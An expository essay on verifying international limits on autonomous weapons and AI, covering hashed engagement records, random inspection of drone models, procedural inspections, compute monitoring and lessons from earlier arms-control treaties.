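In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check compliance without inspecting the weapon. States would keep a tamper-proof record of each engagement and release it if another party challenged them. The proposal was for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, so the record would have to show that a person had decided to attack.

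When an operator approves each of the drone's targets, the control station could save what was on the screen, the operator's command and the time of each. It would then compute a hash of the file, as with signed updates, and send only the hash to an international body within an hour. The record would stay in a military archive. If another state later alleged that the drone had destroyed a lorry on its own, the body would ask for that one record and recompute the hash. A match would prove that nobody had rewritten the record since the attack.

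The one-hour limit matters because a dishonest state would have to forge the record before it knew whether anyone would complain. A state could also combine a day's hashes into one, which would hide the number of its attacks from the body.

But a matching hash does not prove that the record was true to begin with. A program could generate the operator's command. The program could also skip the record, and the state making the challenge would then need its own evidence that a drone had attacked at that place and time. Random challenges would help a little. If 20 of 1,000 records were forgeries and the body asked for 50 at random, it would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one, though somebody would still have to recognise it as a forgery.

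Accurate records would also give armies a good reason to resist the scheme, because they could expose how operators make decisions. A record showing that an operator approved forty targets in four minutes, for example, would be good evidence of the automation bias that worries the group Article 36.

The method works poorly for a drone that picks its own targets after launch. A launch record would prove who sent the drone, what limits it was given and which software version it ran, but would not cover what happened after jamming cut the link. A drone that explodes on impact also destroys its own log.

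### Checking a model without seeing it

Hashes could also let an inspector confirm that a fielded drone carries the approved model, for example when a treaty requires frozen models and a state has declared a fleet of 500 drones that all use the same approved version.

1. On the day of approval, officials load the approved files onto a reference computer. They lock it in a safe on one of their own bases, and both they and the inspectors put seals on the door.
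2. Months later the inspectors arrive at short notice and choose 30 drones by lot. The hosts disconnect each one from every network.
3. For each drone, the inspectors make up a new random number. The drone and the reference computer each combine that number with their own files and compute a hash of the result.
4. The inspectors compare the two hashes, which match only if the files are the same.

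The inspectors see only the hashes and cannot work out the model from them. The new random number stops a drone from storing the right answer in advance and repeating it.

Both sides also have to trust the equipment that reads the drone's memory. The hosts will worry that it copies the model, and the inspectors will worry that someone has rigged it to report a match. Experts on nuclear disarmament have faced the same problem with warheads, whose design inspectors must not learn. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on a device that would measure a warhead's radiation and show only a pass or fail. One way to build trust in such a device is to make several identical copies and let the inspectors pick one to use and another to take apart.

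Before anyone seals the safe, the inspectors could test the reference computer with their own pictures of lorries, learning only whether it passed. They would then have some evidence of how the approved model behaves, as well as proof that the drones carry it.

### How a state could still cheat

The random choice of drones works well against widespread cheating. If 50 of the 500 drones carried a different model, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one among the 30. If only five did, the chance would fall to about 27%. A state with more patience has better options than hoping for luck:

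| What the state does | Does the hash check catch it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Loads another model after the inspectors leave | No | A second visit at short notice |
| Answers from the approved files but flies with a model on a hidden chip | No | Taking a drone apart |
| Keeps altered drones at a base it never declared | No | Satellites, spies or defectors |
| Approves a model that fails in snow | No, because the files match | Tests in snow on the reference computer |
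| Approves code that lowers the threshold in flight and restores it on landing | No, because the files match | Reading the code, or watching a flight |

The last row is the most serious for self-modification, because the drone's instructions for changing itself in flight are part of the approved version. To rule this out, inspectors would have to establish that the hardware cannot write to the memory holding the model and threshold. That is easier than showing that there is no learning function anywhere in the code, which is a practical argument for the physical locks described earlier. But inspectors would have to open some of the drones, and the hosts might refuse.

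The arithmetic behind hashes is simple, and engineers already use them to check software. But checking a weapon's AI this way would require a government to let a rival connect a cable to the weapon, and no state appears to have publicly agreed to that.

### Inspecting the procedures instead

An inspector could instead examine how a state approves its weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. During a challenge inspection, it lets the host cover equipment and remove papers if the host makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. For the drone, inspectors might visit the legal and testing offices, interview staff, and check that each update in the past year has a dated test result and a named person with authority to refuse it.

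The inspection would show whether a state reviews its weapons at all, which is uncertain for most countries, since by one estimate fewer than 20 were known to do so. A state would find it much harder to fake a whole office, with staff who can answer unexpected questions, than to forge one certificate. The inspection would not show whether the reviews were any good, or whether the drones in the field carried the version the lawyers had seen. The state would also have to keep detailed test results secret, because an enemy who learned that the drone misses tanks in snow would know when to attack.

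An easier step is for states to describe their procedures to one another. India and the United States both support some form of voluntary exchange, so this is the only method here with visible backing from a major military power that opposes a treaty in the near term. A government could explain, for example, whether retraining on 300 pictures of tanks with tyres counts as a change that needs a new legal review. Nobody could be sure the explanation was true, but lawyers in other countries would learn what a workable rule looks like. The state's own parliament or courts could also more easily criticise a later update that broke the published rule.

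### Watching the computers that train models

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns large civilian models rather than weapons. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors have something physical to look for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a hash of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat small parts of the run to check that the results match the saved hashes.

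*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, is a fuller survey that describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use these approaches to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development and deployment, with enough overlap that verification would still work if one approach failed. They also say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, so a treaty drafted by 2028 could not assume they would be ready.

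Even a perfect system for detecting large training runs would miss the training of a small image recogniser for a drone. If that training takes 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations and a modern AI chip manages 3 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a single chip can finish in 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A large language model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ calculations would keep 10,000 such chips busy for about 77 days. Inspectors might reasonably hope to notice the language model's training, but to notice the image recogniser's they would have to watch every well-equipped office in the country.

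Monitoring computing power would be more useful for a language model that advises a headquarters, at least when the model is trained from scratch. It would probably not reveal an army's later changes, because retraining an existing model on military data can take a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Counting chips and the hours they run also could not show whether a model was being trained to plan deliveries or to choose targets.

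Baker and colleagues' last three approaches, which rely on people, may be the most relevant to weapons. A secret programme to let drones retrain themselves would need engineers, testers and maintenance crews, any of whom might reveal it. Relying on whistleblowers works much better in a country where they can find a lawyer and a newspaper than in one where they would go to prison, so a treaty that depended on them would expose some parties more than others.

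### Whether an unverified limit is worth having

Sceptics can fairly conclude that a state determined to cheat on these limits would probably get away with it. Some go further and say that such limits are worthless, or even harmful, because they restrain only honest states. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports them. It came into force in 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. AI presents similar difficulties because, like biological weapons, it involves small facilities, civilian equipment and work that looks innocent from outside.

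Other treaties have worked better with little more verification. In 1995 the parties to the convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban has no inspection system either, but no army is known to have made such lasers a regular weapon. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines relies mainly on states' reports on themselves, and its parties have destroyed tens of millions of mines.

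Neither success carries over completely. Mines and blinding lasers leave injuries that show which weapon caused them, but a lorry destroyed by a drone that had lowered its own threshold looks like any other destroyed lorry. Captured drones could supply some evidence in wartime, if enough of the memory survived. The mine treaty also shows how such promises weaken under threat. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave it, because Russia had never joined and they feared a Russian attack. However, they left openly rather than staying in and cheating, which suggests that the treaty had constrained them.

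Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons now have to pursue rules outside the convention, as supporters of the mine ban did. These states could agree to inspections among themselves, but the United States and Russia would probably not join, so the inspections would mostly cover countries that few people worry about.

The more a state could gain by breaking a limit, the more verification the limit needs. A ban on drones that retrain their own target recognisers in flight would require states to give up little, and a state that cheated would risk a scandal for a weapon that might be no better than a permitted one. National laws, exchanges of practice and the occasional whistleblower could plausibly be enough to sustain this limit. But an army facing heavy jamming could gain a great deal by ignoring a rule that a person must approve every attack, and its enemy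 would know that. Without some way to check compliance, each side would have good reason to build drones that can attack without approval, in case the other broke the rule.
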